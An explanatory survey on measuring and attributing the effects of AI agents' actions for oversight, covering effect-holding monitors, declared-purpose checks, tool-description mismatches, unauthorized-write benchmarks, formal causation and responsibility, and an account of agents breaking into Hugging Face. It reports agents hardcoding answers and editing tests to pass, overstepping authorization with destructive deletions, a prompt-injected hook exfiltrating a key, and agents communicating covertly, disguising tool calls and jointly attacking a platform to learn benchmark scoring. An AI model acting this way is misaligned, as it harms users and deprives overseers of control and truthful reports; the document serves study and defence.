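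Some effects can't wait until the end of the task. The installer in E2 needs the missing library before the tests can run, so someone has to decide on its request immediately. Hempel and colleagues sort effects by how long they can wait. Kairos can hold a file change in a copy that only the agent sees. It can also hold a request and give the agent a stand-in reply if the agent doesn't need the real one yet. If the agent does need the real reply, Kairos has to decide on the request before sending it.

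Waiting to judge an effect can reveal its purpose. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, an agent reads instructions on a web page to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone commits code to the repository. Many projects use hooks, so the monitor can't determine whether this one is malicious. Kairos holds the file and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits its code, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an attacker. Kairos blocks the request and discards the hook.

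The evidence for this approach is stronger than the evidence for Cordon because some of it comes from a benchmark that other researchers built. On AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, Kairos reduced the success rate of attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. A stricter version, which refused effects that its written policy couldn't approve instead of holding them, stopped about as many attacks, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks with it. By default, a language model decides what to do with the held effects. An attacker may be able to fool this model, but even then the model can't override the written policy.

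### Consequences after release

The main objection to this view is that it doesn't count what an effect causes after the monitor releases it. A colleague may act on a message that the agent sent, or a second agent may read the report and edit code (E6). Even a GET request that passes all five tests could delete a record on a badly designed server. Holding an effect reveals only the consequences that appear before its release. The hook was detected because the agent committed its code while Kairos was still holding the file. A job scheduled for the next day would do nothing suspicious during a ten-minute task. If the monitor releases the job file and cron runs outside the boundary, the footprint includes the new job but not the logs it deletes.

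A monitor can't guarantee anything about events it has no power to stop. Hempel and colleagues treat an effect as irreversible from the moment of release. Chen and colleagues offer only to record what Cordon has released and to support attempts to compensate for it. A footprint that also included later consequences would mix effects the monitor controlled with effects someone had inferred. An operator worried about later consequences can act before release, for example by forbidding new scheduled jobs.

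This justifies limiting the guarantees made for the monitor, but not leaving the deletion out of an account of what the call did. The logs are gone whether or not a monitor could have saved them, and whoever has to restore them needs to know why. The operator can cover more consequences by moving cron and the second agent inside the boundary, so that their file changes pass the same checkpoint. But the boundary can't extend to the package server or the colleague, because the operator controls neither.

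## The footprint compared with what was declared or authorized

A complete list of effects can be too long to use. A routine test run may write thousands of cache files and download dozens of packages, while an overseer is mostly looking for the few effects that nobody expected. On this view, an overseer mainly needs to see how what happened differs from what someone declared or authorized. The list would then include only effects that nobody declared or authorized, regardless of their size.

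An overseer can compare the effects with the agent's stated purpose, the tool's description or the user's authorization. The results of these comparisons differ for `run_tests.sh`. Suppose the developer asked for passing tests, the agent says it is running the tests as a check that changes nothing, and the shell tool is described as running commands. Suppose also that the overseer has a record of all six events.

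| Event | Agent's stated purpose | Tool's description | User's authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: report | Conflict, since a file changed | No conflict | Probably covered |
| E2: installer | Conflict, if it installs anything | No conflict | Debatable |
| E3: background process | Unclear | No conflict | Debatable |
| E4: scheduled job | Conflict | No conflict | Not covered |
| E5: deletion | Conflict | No conflict | Not covered |
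| E6: second agent | No bearing | No bearing | Depends on the second agent's instructions |

The shell tool's description rules nothing out, so comparing the footprint with a tool's description is useful only for narrower tools. The agent's statement rules out even the harmless report. The user's authorization is the most useful comparison here, but it is the hardest of the three to determine precisely.

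### What the agent says it is doing

The harness in *EPISTEME* makes the agent state its purpose in a form that software can check. Its shell tool requires a free-text reason and one of seven types along with the command.

| Type | Purpose | Changes the type allows |
|---|---|---|
| `collect-info` | Looking around | None |
| `test-hypothesis` | An experiment to test a belief | None |
| `verify` | Rerunning a known check on finished work | None |
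| `setup` | Preparing the environment | Any |
| `change-state` | A lasting change that is part of the work | Any |
| `revert` | Undoing an earlier change | Only to files that a `change-state` call changed |
| `cleanup` | Removing temporary files | Only deletions of files the agent created |

Each shell call then goes through the same steps:

1. The harness rejects the call if the type is missing or the reason is shorter than 20 characters.
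2. It computes a hash of every file in the workspace.
3. It runs the command, then hashes the files again and keeps the differences.
4. A checker compares the differences with the declared type.
5. The harness adds the declaration, the effects and the checker's findings to a journal that the agent can't edit.

The checker reports a contradiction if a call's effects prove its declared type false, for example when a `verify` call changes a file. It warns if a call merely looks suspicious, such as a `collect-info` call whose command contains `rm`. It also flags every change to files the operator marked as protected, whatever the declared type.

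In *EPISTEME*'s main example, an agent can't get a test to pass. It runs a command that comments out line 22 of the test file, and declares the command a read-only experiment. The file's hash changes, so the checker reports a contradiction. The command also triggers a warning, and the test file is protected.

Comparing hashes is simple, but it misses files that the command creates and deletes before returning, and secrets that the command only reads. If a background process edits a file after the second round of hashing, the edit either falls between two comparisons and goes undetected, or appears to belong to a later call.

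The researchers prevent effects outside the workspace by running commands in a sandbox that has no network access and confines them to the workspace. Every lasting effect is therefore in the workspace, which the harness checks. In this sandbox, `run_tests.sh` could write its report, but it couldn't download the missing library or add a job to the machine's scheduler. On an ordinary developer's machine, it could do both without changing the workspace.

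### Agents that disclosed their own cheating

The researchers tested the harness on tasks from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). In each task, the tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass them only by cheating, either by tampering with the tests or by writing code that returns the wrong answers they expect. The right response is to report the faulty tests.

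Two models attempted 206 tasks each and completed 400 runs in total.

| Model | Completed runs | Misbehaving runs | Cheating disclosed in a stated reason | Declared type contradicted by effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 197 | 18 | 14 | 1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 203 | 31 | 30 | 2 |
| Total | 400 | 49 | 44 | 3 |

The journal exposed 44 of the 49 misbehaving runs, or 90%, but the agents disclosed the cheating in their stated reasons in all 44. The effects contradicted the declared type in only 3 runs, and the agents had disclosed the cheating in those too. One agent's reason began, "Replace the incorrect formula with a hardcoded lookup table of expected values." Two people judged the reasons without knowing which model had written them and initially agreed on 46 of the 49 runs.

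There were few contradictions partly because of how the agents cheated. In 33 runs they tailored their code to the faulty test, always with a file-editing tool. The harness itself assigns a type to those tools, so the agent declares nothing that the effects could contradict. Requiring a declaration would probably not have helped, because an agent that writes a lookup table and declares `change-state` has described the change correctly. Only its reason can reveal that the change is a cheat.

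The experiment is therefore better evidence that these agents were candid than that checking effects works. The harness took no action on its findings during the tests, so the agents lost nothing by being frank. An agent that wanted to hide a cheat could declare every command `change-state`, which the checker never contradicts, and give a bland reason. The reasons in the five unexposed runs were already uninformative. In three, the agent edited a test and gave a reason that only described what was wrong with the test.

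The researchers also did not run the same models without declarations, so we can't tell whether an ordinary transcript would have revealed as much. They report contradictions only for the misbehaving runs, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. An honest agent that declared `run_tests.sh` as `verify` would trigger a false alarm, because the script writes a report.

Other experiments suggest that stating a purpose does little to restrain an agent unless something acts on the statement. In *Intent Contracts* (2026), a strong model working alone took unauthorized actions in 15 of 96 runs. When the instructions also asked for a statement of intent that nobody would read, the number was 10, a difference that could easily be chance. The agent wrote the statement in only 14 of the 30 runs in which it changed anything. When a reviewer had to approve commands, the agent took unauthorized actions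 in 10 runs if the reviewer could not see the stated intent and in 2 if the reviewer could. The reviewer approved about three quarters of the proposed changes in both cases, so the improvement did not come simply from rejecting a larger share. The agent also proposed changes in fewer runs when the reviewer could see its intent.

*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that retrieve more private data than a request requires. On requests that were not fully precise, the agents made 2.28 times as many tool calls as necessary. Asking them to justify each planned call raised this to 2.42, apparently because the models treated having a reason for a call as permission to make it. When the agents also had to drop the calls they couldn't justify, the figure fell to 1.68. A declaration is useful as something to check, but asking for one is not a safeguard by itself.

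### What the tool's description leaves out

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A program called an MCP server provides each tool with a name, a list of arguments and a written description. The model can't see the tool's code, so it chooses tools based on this information. A server may add annotations, such as a hint that a tool only reads data, but the server's developer writes those too.

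Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often the descriptions are wrong. They call a tool inconsistent if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim

where Φ is what the tool is for, Ψ is its effects on its surroundings, and the subscripts distinguish what the description claims from what the code does. The second condition is the failure of the rule that an action should do nothing beyond the request, with the description in place of the request. A tool may list effects it doesn't have, but it may not have effects it doesn't list. Shi and colleagues divide undeclared effects into three categories, each of which could occur in a tool described only as searching local files by name:

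- Resource overconsumption: the tool first builds an index of the entire disk.
- State mutation: it changes the permissions of the folder it searches.
- Data leakage: it uploads the search term to an outside server.

Their detector, DCIChecker, gathers a tool's code, including functions it calls up to three levels down, and lists sensitive operations such as network requests. It then asks a language model whether the description is consistent with the code and, separately, whether it is inconsistent. If the answers conflict, a third prompt has the model weigh the two explanations. The wording of the question made a large difference in a test on 400 tools that people had labeled. Asking only about consistency found 47% of the inconsistent tools. Asking only about inconsistency found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged were actually consistent. The combined method classified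 96.75% of the tools correctly.

The researchers applied DCIChecker to 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. Of these tools, 2,170 had no description. DCIChecker checked the other 17,030 and found 1,907 inconsistent ones, which is 11.2% of those it checked and 9.9% of the whole sample. Inconsistent tools appeared on 35% of the servers.

The most common fault in these cases was a description of something the code couldn't do. Undeclared effects were the main fault in 24.8% of cases, or roughly 470 tools, a little under 3% of those checked. Some of the other cases also involved undeclared effects, but the researchers counted each tool only under its main fault.

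Some of the real examples are serious. A tool described as converting PDF files locally uploads them to an outside service. Another, which supposedly just repeats a message, adds a secret key to its reply. A third is described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on an exchange, but it places the order without asking.

DCIChecker probably misses more inconsistent tools than its accuracy suggests. It had flagged half of the 400 labeled tools, but only one in nine in the full sample. People found 8 false alarms among the 200 flagged tools and 5 misses among the 200 others. If the same rates hold for the full sample, DCIChecker raised about 76 false alarms and missed about 380 inconsistent tools. It would then have caught about 83% of the inconsistent tools, and about 13% of all descriptions would be inconsistent. Five misses are too few for a precise estimate, but the labeled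 sample clearly understates the share of inconsistent tools that DCIChecker missed.

DCIChecker reads code without running it, so it can find what a tool might do but not what the tool did in a particular call. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a system that compares a tool's description with its behavior as it runs. The system records mismatches, such as undeclared network traffic, and a separate policy determines whether to warn, restrict or block. An overseer investigating one call needs this kind of comparison, since a tool that sometimes uploads files may not have done so in that call.

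### Writes that nobody authorized

An agent can use accurately described tools, for the purpose it states, and still do something the user never allowed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* measures this with SABench, a benchmark of simulated email, calendar and ticket systems. It defines collateral damage as

CD(τ) = W(τ) \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)

where τ is the record of the agent's tool calls and W(τ) is the set of writes that succeeded, meaning calls that changed something. A_explicit is the set of writes that the user's request authorizes. A_implicit covers only marking an email as read while handling it. The backslash means "remove from the first set everything in the second."

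Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel the April 22 meeting in a weekly series. The agent cancels that meeting and then the whole series:

- W(τ) = {cancel the April 22 meeting, cancel the series}
- A_explicit = {cancel the April 22 meeting}
- CD(τ) = {cancel the series}

A benchmark that checks only whether the agent cancelled the April 22 meeting would give this run full marks. A comparison with inaction would list both cancellations without showing which one the user wanted.

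Eleven models each attempted 201 tasks once. The request was ambiguous in 45 of the tasks. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the third-quarter plan, but two emails match. The agent's instructions told it to ask the user in such cases, so any write before asking counts as unauthorized.

| Tasks | Runs | Runs with an unauthorized write | Runs that met the goal | Unauthorized writes among those |
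|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 495 | 192 (38.8%) | 495 | 192 (38.8%) |
| Other | 1,716 | 145 (8.4%) | 1,477 | 60 (4.1%) |
| All | 2,211 | 337 (15.2%) | 1,972 | 252 (12.8%) |

The study emphasizes that 12.8% of the runs that met the goal also contained an unauthorized write. This figure is misleading by itself because 192 of the 252 cases come from the ambiguous tasks, which have no goal conditions, so every run on them counts as having met the goal. The rate for the other tasks is 4.1%, still about one successful run in 25, and is a better estimate of how often an agent does its job but also does something it had no permission to do.

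The rate of unauthorized writes for all tasks ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and success rates did not predict it. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each met the goal in about 88% of runs, but their rates were 23.9% and 7.5%, respectively.

Newer models also exceed their authorization. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on 286 tasks in three harnesses. The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs and in 19.1% of the runs that completed the task.

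These rates aren't directly comparable with SABench's. SABench lists the writes that each request permits, so a reasonable write that its designers forgot to list counts as a violation. Zhang and colleagues instead list specific actions that each request doesn't authorize, so their count misses any violation they didn't foresee, as they acknowledge. For oversight, overcounting violations is usually better than undercounting them, because someone can review and dismiss a flagged write.

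Zhang and colleagues also argue that exceeding authorization matters even when it does no damage. In their example, a user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete, and the agent deletes a few promotions of no value to the user, taking the decision away from them. In paired versions of the same tasks, agents overstepped at similar rates whether the extra action was directly harmful (17.9%) or not (20.8%), so a benchmark that counts only harm would miss many of these cases.

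### Agents that work through a shell

SABench counts writes only within its simulated tools, which seriously limits its use for coding agents. Each tool makes one known change, so the record of successful calls is also a complete record of effects. There can't be a gap between a call and its effects, as there can be when a coding agent runs `run_tests.sh` and the command doesn't show what the script does. The researchers note that extending the method to coding agents would require permissions for particular paths and files, and a way to extract the writes from file comparisons.

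*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this. It tests agents on DevOps work (building, releasing and running software systems). Its benchmark has 69 kinds of task, such as deleting a stale branch or restarting a test service, each worded 32 ways, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The wordings differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target and how far a mistake would spread, while the machine and the correct action stay the same.

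After each run, a program compares the machine's state before and after, together with command logs, to look for two kinds of violation. In a wrong-target violation, the agent acted on something other than the intended object. In an over-scope violation, it did more than the task required, for example by using an unnecessarily destructive command on the right object.

Across five combinations of harness and model, agents committed at least one violation in 27.0 to 46.3% of all runs, or 55.8 to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted instead of asking or stopping. The paper's summary gives the higher range. How precisely the request identified the target mattered most. When agents acted, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs if the request named the target exactly, but in only 8.6% if it used the vaguest references, such as "the old one." The possible damage barely affected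 whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% when it could spread.

Most of these prompts are deliberately vague, so the rates measure how agents handle vague instructions, not how often ordinary work goes wrong. Each task counts only one action as correct, so an agent could lose credit for choosing a defensible alternative. The tests used real versions of common tools such as `git` but simulated heavier services.

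*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts an unauthorized action if it changes anything or reads from a listed sensitive location, such as the folder that holds a user's login keys. A file comparison can't detect reads, so the researchers also log shell commands and the agent's own tool events. In one scenario, a user asks for a folder to be tidied and the agent deletes `.env.old`, the only copy of the production credentials.

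The researchers found that stating the authorization in the prompt changes how the agent behaves. In 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the prompt spelled out the permitted scope, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when they removed that text. The difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a larger set where other features of the prompts varied too. A benchmark that puts the permissions in the prompt, so that everyone agrees on them, may therefore make agents look more careful than they are with ordinary requests. The finding can help people who deploy agents, because writing down the scope takes little effort.

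The harness mattered even more. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

### How far authorization can be pinned down

People rarely say exactly what they authorize. A user who asks an agent to reply to a customer's complaint hasn't said whether the agent may also comment on the internal ticket about the same problem. SABench counts the comment as unauthorized, but a thoughtful human assistant might have added it. If the designers settle such cases by judgment, the reported rates partly measure that judgment.

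The SABench researchers respond by recounting the same runs under more permissive policies.

| Policy | Runs with an unauthorized write |
|---|---|
| Default | 15.2% |
| Also permit routine bookkeeping, such as comments on tickets the user authorized changing | 15.2% |
| Permit any further change to an item the user authorized changing | 13.3% |
| Count only writes visible outside the workspace | 7.6% |

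The models rank similarly under all three policies. The correlation with the default ranking is 1.00 for the bookkeeping policy, 0.96 for the same-item policy and 0.83 for the external-only policy.

They also asked three people to judge 106 writes without seeing the benchmark's labels. A majority gave a clear yes or no on 78 writes and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of them. On the other six, the majority would have allowed a write that the benchmark flagged. But 28 writes, about a quarter, had no clear majority.

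This is a good defense of the comparisons between models, which hold under any of these policies, but a weaker one of the rate itself, which halves under the external-only policy. A quarter of the sampled writes may have no correct label at all. Anyone who reports a rate of unauthorized effects should state the policy they used, just as anyone who compares an action with inaction should state the no-op they used.

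Zhang, Wan and colleagues distinguish what a request literally requires, what the user would actually want and what an organization's rules permit. They measure overstepping against the literal request, so an agent that fetches the transaction history when a user asks for a bank balance has overstepped. SABench would not count this call, because fetching data is not a write. People judged 340 of these extra calls and found 71.2% unwanted and 11.8% wanted, with no preference about the rest. The unwanted share was 93.3% for precise requests and 63.9% for vague ones. A literal reading therefore approximates the user's wishes well when the request is precise, but it is least reliable for vague requests, where the benchmarks find the most overstepping.

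Alternative policies can't recover effects that are missing from the record. A comparison of the project folder misses the scheduled job, so subtracting what the developer authorized may leave nothing, just as it would for a script that added no job. Comparing effects with declarations or permissions therefore can't replace tracing or a checkpoint, because one of those has to supply the effects to compare.

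The full footprint remains necessary even after the subtraction, because someone restoring a file may need to trace a deletion that the user authorized.

Checking permissions also doesn't show whether E5 is an effect of the agent's call. The developer authorized neither the job nor the deletion, but the scheduler started the job, and the logs might have been due for deletion that night anyway. Someone has to establish that the call caused the deletion before an overseer can say that the agent deleted the logs without permission.

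## The footprint as what the action actually caused

Suppose the machine in the running example already had a nightly clean-up that would have deleted the old logs at midnight. The job that `run_tests.sh` added deletes them in the afternoon, so the clean-up finds nothing to delete. The logs would have been gone by the next morning even without the call, so a comparison with inaction at that point shows no difference. A provenance search connects the call to the deletion, but also to the nightly backup and everything else that cron starts. Most people would say that the call deleted the logs and had nothing to do with the backup. To get that answer, we can define the footprint as the events that the action actually caused, which requires a definition of "caused."

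### One action under many descriptions

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined someone who flips a switch, turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, he held that these are three descriptions of one action. Joel Feinberg used the term "accordion effect" for the way we can describe an act narrowly or stretch the description to include its results. Davidson concluded that people only ever move their bodies, and "the rest is up to nature." Similarly, a language model only ever produces text, and the harness and the machine determine what happens next.

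On this account, "submitted a shell command," "added a scheduled job" and "deleted the old logs" can all describe one tool call. Whether the action was intentional depends on the description. The person intentionally flipped the switch but didn't intentionally alert the burglar, and an agent can delete logs while intending only to run tests. An overseer can therefore ask what the agent did without first settling what it intended. But a description can include only results that the act caused, so the account needs a separate test for causation.

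### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Courts often use the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a standard case where the test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw therefore fails the but-for test, even though it broke the bottle. The nightly clean-up plays the same role as Billy's throw.

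Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition for such cases in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. All three versions use a structural causal model, which has two kinds of variables. Exogenous variables represent background conditions from outside the model, and each endogenous variable has an equation that determines its value from the other variables. To find out what would have happened if an endogenous variable had been different, we replace its equation with the new value and solve the other equations again.

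Here is a model of the deleted logs, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. The background conditions determine J and N.

| Variable | Equation | What happened | Without the call | Without the call, holding ND at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J: the call adds a job | Set by background | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| N: a nightly clean-up is scheduled | Set by background | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| JD: the added job deletes the logs | JD = J | 1 | 0 | 0 |
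| ND: the clean-up deletes the logs | ND = N and not JD | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D: the logs are gone by morning | D = JD or ND | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ both happened.
- AC2: There are a different value x′ for X and a set W of other variables such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values.
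- AC3: No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

In symbols, AC2 requires [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, where w stands for the actual values of W. If W is empty, this is the but-for test. X can consist of several variables, and AC3 removes any that contribute nothing. Without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

The table's last column shows that the call meets AC2. The scheduled clean-up actually deleted nothing, so we may hold ND at 0, and then the logs survive without the call. The scheduled clean-up doesn't meet AC2, because if we set N to 0, the added job still deletes the logs, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values. The call did not cause the nightly backup to run, since cron would have started it anyway.

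The 2001 version differs only in AC2, which lets the variables in W take values they never had and therefore needs two parts. Part (a) requires some setting of W under which changing X prevents the outcome. Part (b) requires that, if X keeps its actual value, the outcome still occurs under that setting, even when we return any of the variables outside W to their actual values. Part (b) excludes the clean-up. If the call had never added its job, the outcome would depend on the clean-up. But ND was actually 0, and returning it to 0 saves the logs even though the clean-up is still scheduled.

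The 2005 revision closed a gap in part (b) by requiring it to hold even if only some of the variables in W change. Suppose one agent writes a deletion script, a second agent never runs it, and a third deletes the logs by hand. Under the 2001 version, writing the unused script is a cause of the deletion, because it would have mattered if the second agent had run the script and the third had done nothing. Under the revision, it is not a cause, because the logs survive if the third agent does nothing and the second still doesn't run the script.

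### Eleven requests to one server

A server fails if it receives 10 requests at once, and 11 agents send one each. If any one agent had not sent its request, the server would still have received 10 and failed. No request passes the but-for test, so comparing each agent's request with inaction gives 11 footprints that all omit the failure. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) discusses the same problem in ethics. Consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, condemns an act only if it makes a difference, so it seems unable to condemn any of the acts that together do the harm.

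Under the 2001 definition, each request is a cause. If one agent other than the first had sent nothing, the remaining ten requests would be just enough to make the server fail, so the failure would depend on whether the first agent sent its request.

The 2015 definition doesn't allow this step, because the other agent did send a request. Preventing the failure requires changing two requests at once, so each cause is a pair of requests. Any two of the 11 requests form such a pair, which gives 11 × 10 / 2 = 55 causes, and each request is part of 10 of them. Halpern points out that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under the 2015 definition.

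This extra complication lets the 2015 definition distinguish a failure that needed every agent's request from one that would have happened with one request fewer, which the 2001 definition treats alike. If exactly 10 agents had sent requests, each request would have been a cause by itself, since the server would not have failed without it. The choice between the definitions matters less for listing effects, because under either one the failure belongs in all 11 footprints.

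Lawyers have a similar test, Richard Wright's NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Each request passes, because it belongs to a set of 10 that was just enough to bring the server down. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with the structural definition.

### How much each agent contributed

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the 2001 definition into a number. If X is a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is

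1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables we must change before the outcome depends on X. If X is not a cause, the degree is 0. For the 11 requests, k = 1, so each has a degree of 1/2. With exactly 10 requests each would have a degree of 1, and with 20 each would have 1/11. In their own example, a candidate wins a vote 11–0, and five votes would have to change before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

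The degrees of the 11 requests add up to 5.5 rather than 1, so they are not shares of a total. When the eleventh agent joins in, everyone else's degree halves, although the other 10 do exactly what they would have done without it. The degree is a reasonable measure of how close an agent's action came to being decisive, but a poor basis for penalties, because agents could lower their own degree by recruiting others.

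There is some evidence that the measure matches how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a game of counting triangles. Chockler and Halpern's measure was a better predictor of how participants assigned responsibility than a simple counterfactual test or a measure of how far each player's count was from the right one.

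Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect given what it knows. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Suppose one of the 11 agents thought there was a 90% chance that it was alone and a 10% chance that 10 others would send requests too. Its degree of blame is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05, well below its degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern note that in law, what someone should have known often matters more than what they knew, and the same may be true for agents.

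### Causes in a program's log

A handful of yes-or-no variables is a poor way to represent real programs, which act in sequence and wait for one another. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) defines causes directly on the log of several programs that exchange messages. In the main example, a user who wants to log in to a server receives a key that supposedly belongs to it. The user asks three notaries whether the key is genuine and accepts the majority's answer. The key came from an attacker, all three notaries falsely vouch for it, and the attacker gets the user's password and enters the account.

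The analysis has two phases:

1. Find a smallest opening portion of the log that is enough for the violation, keeping the order in which the programs communicated. This removes whatever happened afterward or elsewhere.
2. Replace some of the remaining steps with dummy steps that return arbitrary values, so that the other programs can continue. If the violation still occurs whatever the values are, those steps only enabled progress. A smallest set of steps that is still sufficient is an actual cause.

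For the stolen password, this gives three independent causes, each containing actions of the attacker, the user, the server and two of the three notaries. The user needed a reply from the third notary to continue, but the reply's content made no difference. Each notary appears in two of the three causes, so none is cleared.

This method looks for a smallest set of actions that was enough to cause the harm, whereas Halpern's 2015 definition looks for a smallest set that would have to change to prevent it. With three notaries, both sets contain two notaries. With the 11 requests, the sets differ in size, because any 10 requests were enough to bring the server down but changing any two would have kept it running. An investigator would use the sets of 10 to explain the failure and the pairs to find how little would have prevented it.

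The user in this example followed the protocol and is still part of every cause. Datta and colleagues accept this because they treat cause and blame as separate questions. To assign blame, they compare each program that ran with the one that was supposed to run. Someone can also break the rules without causing the harm. In the film *Flight*, a pilot drinks before a flight, but the plane goes into a dive because maintenance staff failed to replace a part. Similarly, an agent can exceed its authorization in the same hour that something else breaks the server.

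Datta and colleagues prove that their method always finds at least one cause for a broad class of security violations. However, they work with a simple programming language that has no loops or branches, and they assume an accurate log. A language-model agent may also issue a different command when rerun, so an investigator would have to hold the model's recorded outputs fixed and test only what followed from them.

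### A proposal to compute responsibility

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that nobody can assign responsibility for an agent's harm unless the system keeps suitable records from the start. By provenance they mean more than a graph of system events. Their records would also cover who built each component and what each party could have foreseen. Their measure of a party's causal contribution is

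κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

where p is a party such as a model developer, ω is the harm and τ is the sequence of states and actions that occurred. τ₋ₚ is the same sequence with p's relevant decisions removed or neutralized. If the harm had a probability of 0.8 as things were and would have had 0.2 without the party's decisions, κ is 0.6.

A party is responsible only for harms it could reasonably have foreseen. This depends on what an informed person in that role should have anticipated, so a company can't escape responsibility by neglecting its safety tests. For foreseeable harms, the party's responsibility, ρ, is proportional to κ. The shares of all parties, plus a remainder, must add up to 1. The remainder falls on institutions, such as regulators or certifiers, that could have closed the gap but didn't.

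Hu and colleagues call the complete record a responsibility tensor. It is a table with three indices: the party, the harm and a dimension such as law or professional standards. A weighted sum over the dimensions gives ρ. If a developer scores 0.5 for law and 0.25 for standards, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, then ρ = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

The formula has the same weakness as the but-for test. Suppose 11 companies each run one of the agents that brought the server down. The server was certain to fail with or without any one company's request, so κ = 1 − 1 = 0 for every company. Each company's share of responsibility is then 0, and institutions bear all of it. If a single company ran all 11 agents, removing its decisions would remove all the requests, and its κ would be 1. The proposal therefore works well when one party controls many agents but fails when many parties each contribute a little, which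 is the situation Hu and colleagues most want to address. Basing κ on Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility would avoid this problem.

Hu and colleagues also report experiments on four agent benchmarks, in which trained monitors predicted from the first steps of a run whether it would fail. The monitors did much better than chance and better than a language model without special training. These results are stronger evidence that failure can be predicted than that causal contribution can be estimated during a run, which is what Hu and colleagues conclude, because the monitors never compare a run with what would have happened without a given party. In one example, a monitor associates badly aimed search queries with a 51% risk of failure. Hu and colleagues then use their own judgment to assign part of the responsibility to the developer of the search skill for not specifying its limits.

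They answer two objections to the proposal. The first is that such records would slow deployment, and they reply that lack of trust already slows it more. The second is that people will never agree on the weights. They reply that writing the weights down at least makes the disagreement visible, which seems right, although someone else would still have to settle it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

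In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days.

The agents were working on a benchmark of hacking tasks, many of which were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. Roughly 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. The main aim of the attack seems to have been to learn how the benchmark was scored.

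METR could credit several important steps to individual agents, which had given themselves names.

| Agent | Its part, according to METR |
|---|---|
| PHASEONE10841 | Started the main message board and apparently prompted the search for Hugging Face credentials |
| 38148c | Found working credentials and, a day later, the first way in |
| CURRENT | Reproduced that result and posted it, after which hundreds of agents joined |
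| JAN183411 | Gained much deeper access and became a main coordinator |
| PHASEONE[big] | Sent about 10% of the board's assignments during its active periods, though few concerned the attack |

The evidence for who wrote each message is good. METR took 100 random messages and looked for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents whose transcripts it held were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. However, the transcripts have gaps, and in at least 96 transcripts agents disguised a tool call as something else, though METR found only small tests of this technique. METR also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents it describes as often unreliable.

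We can know which agent took a step without knowing what the step caused. When JAN183411 gained deeper access, many other agents were attempting the same, and one of them might have succeeded soon afterward. If so, the eventual breach would have happened anyway, and the step fails the but-for test. The step can still be a cause under Halpern's definition, which allows us to hold fixed what the other agents had actually achieved. The same reasoning applies to PHASEONE10841, since some agents had started a different board about five hours earlier and might have organized themselves there.

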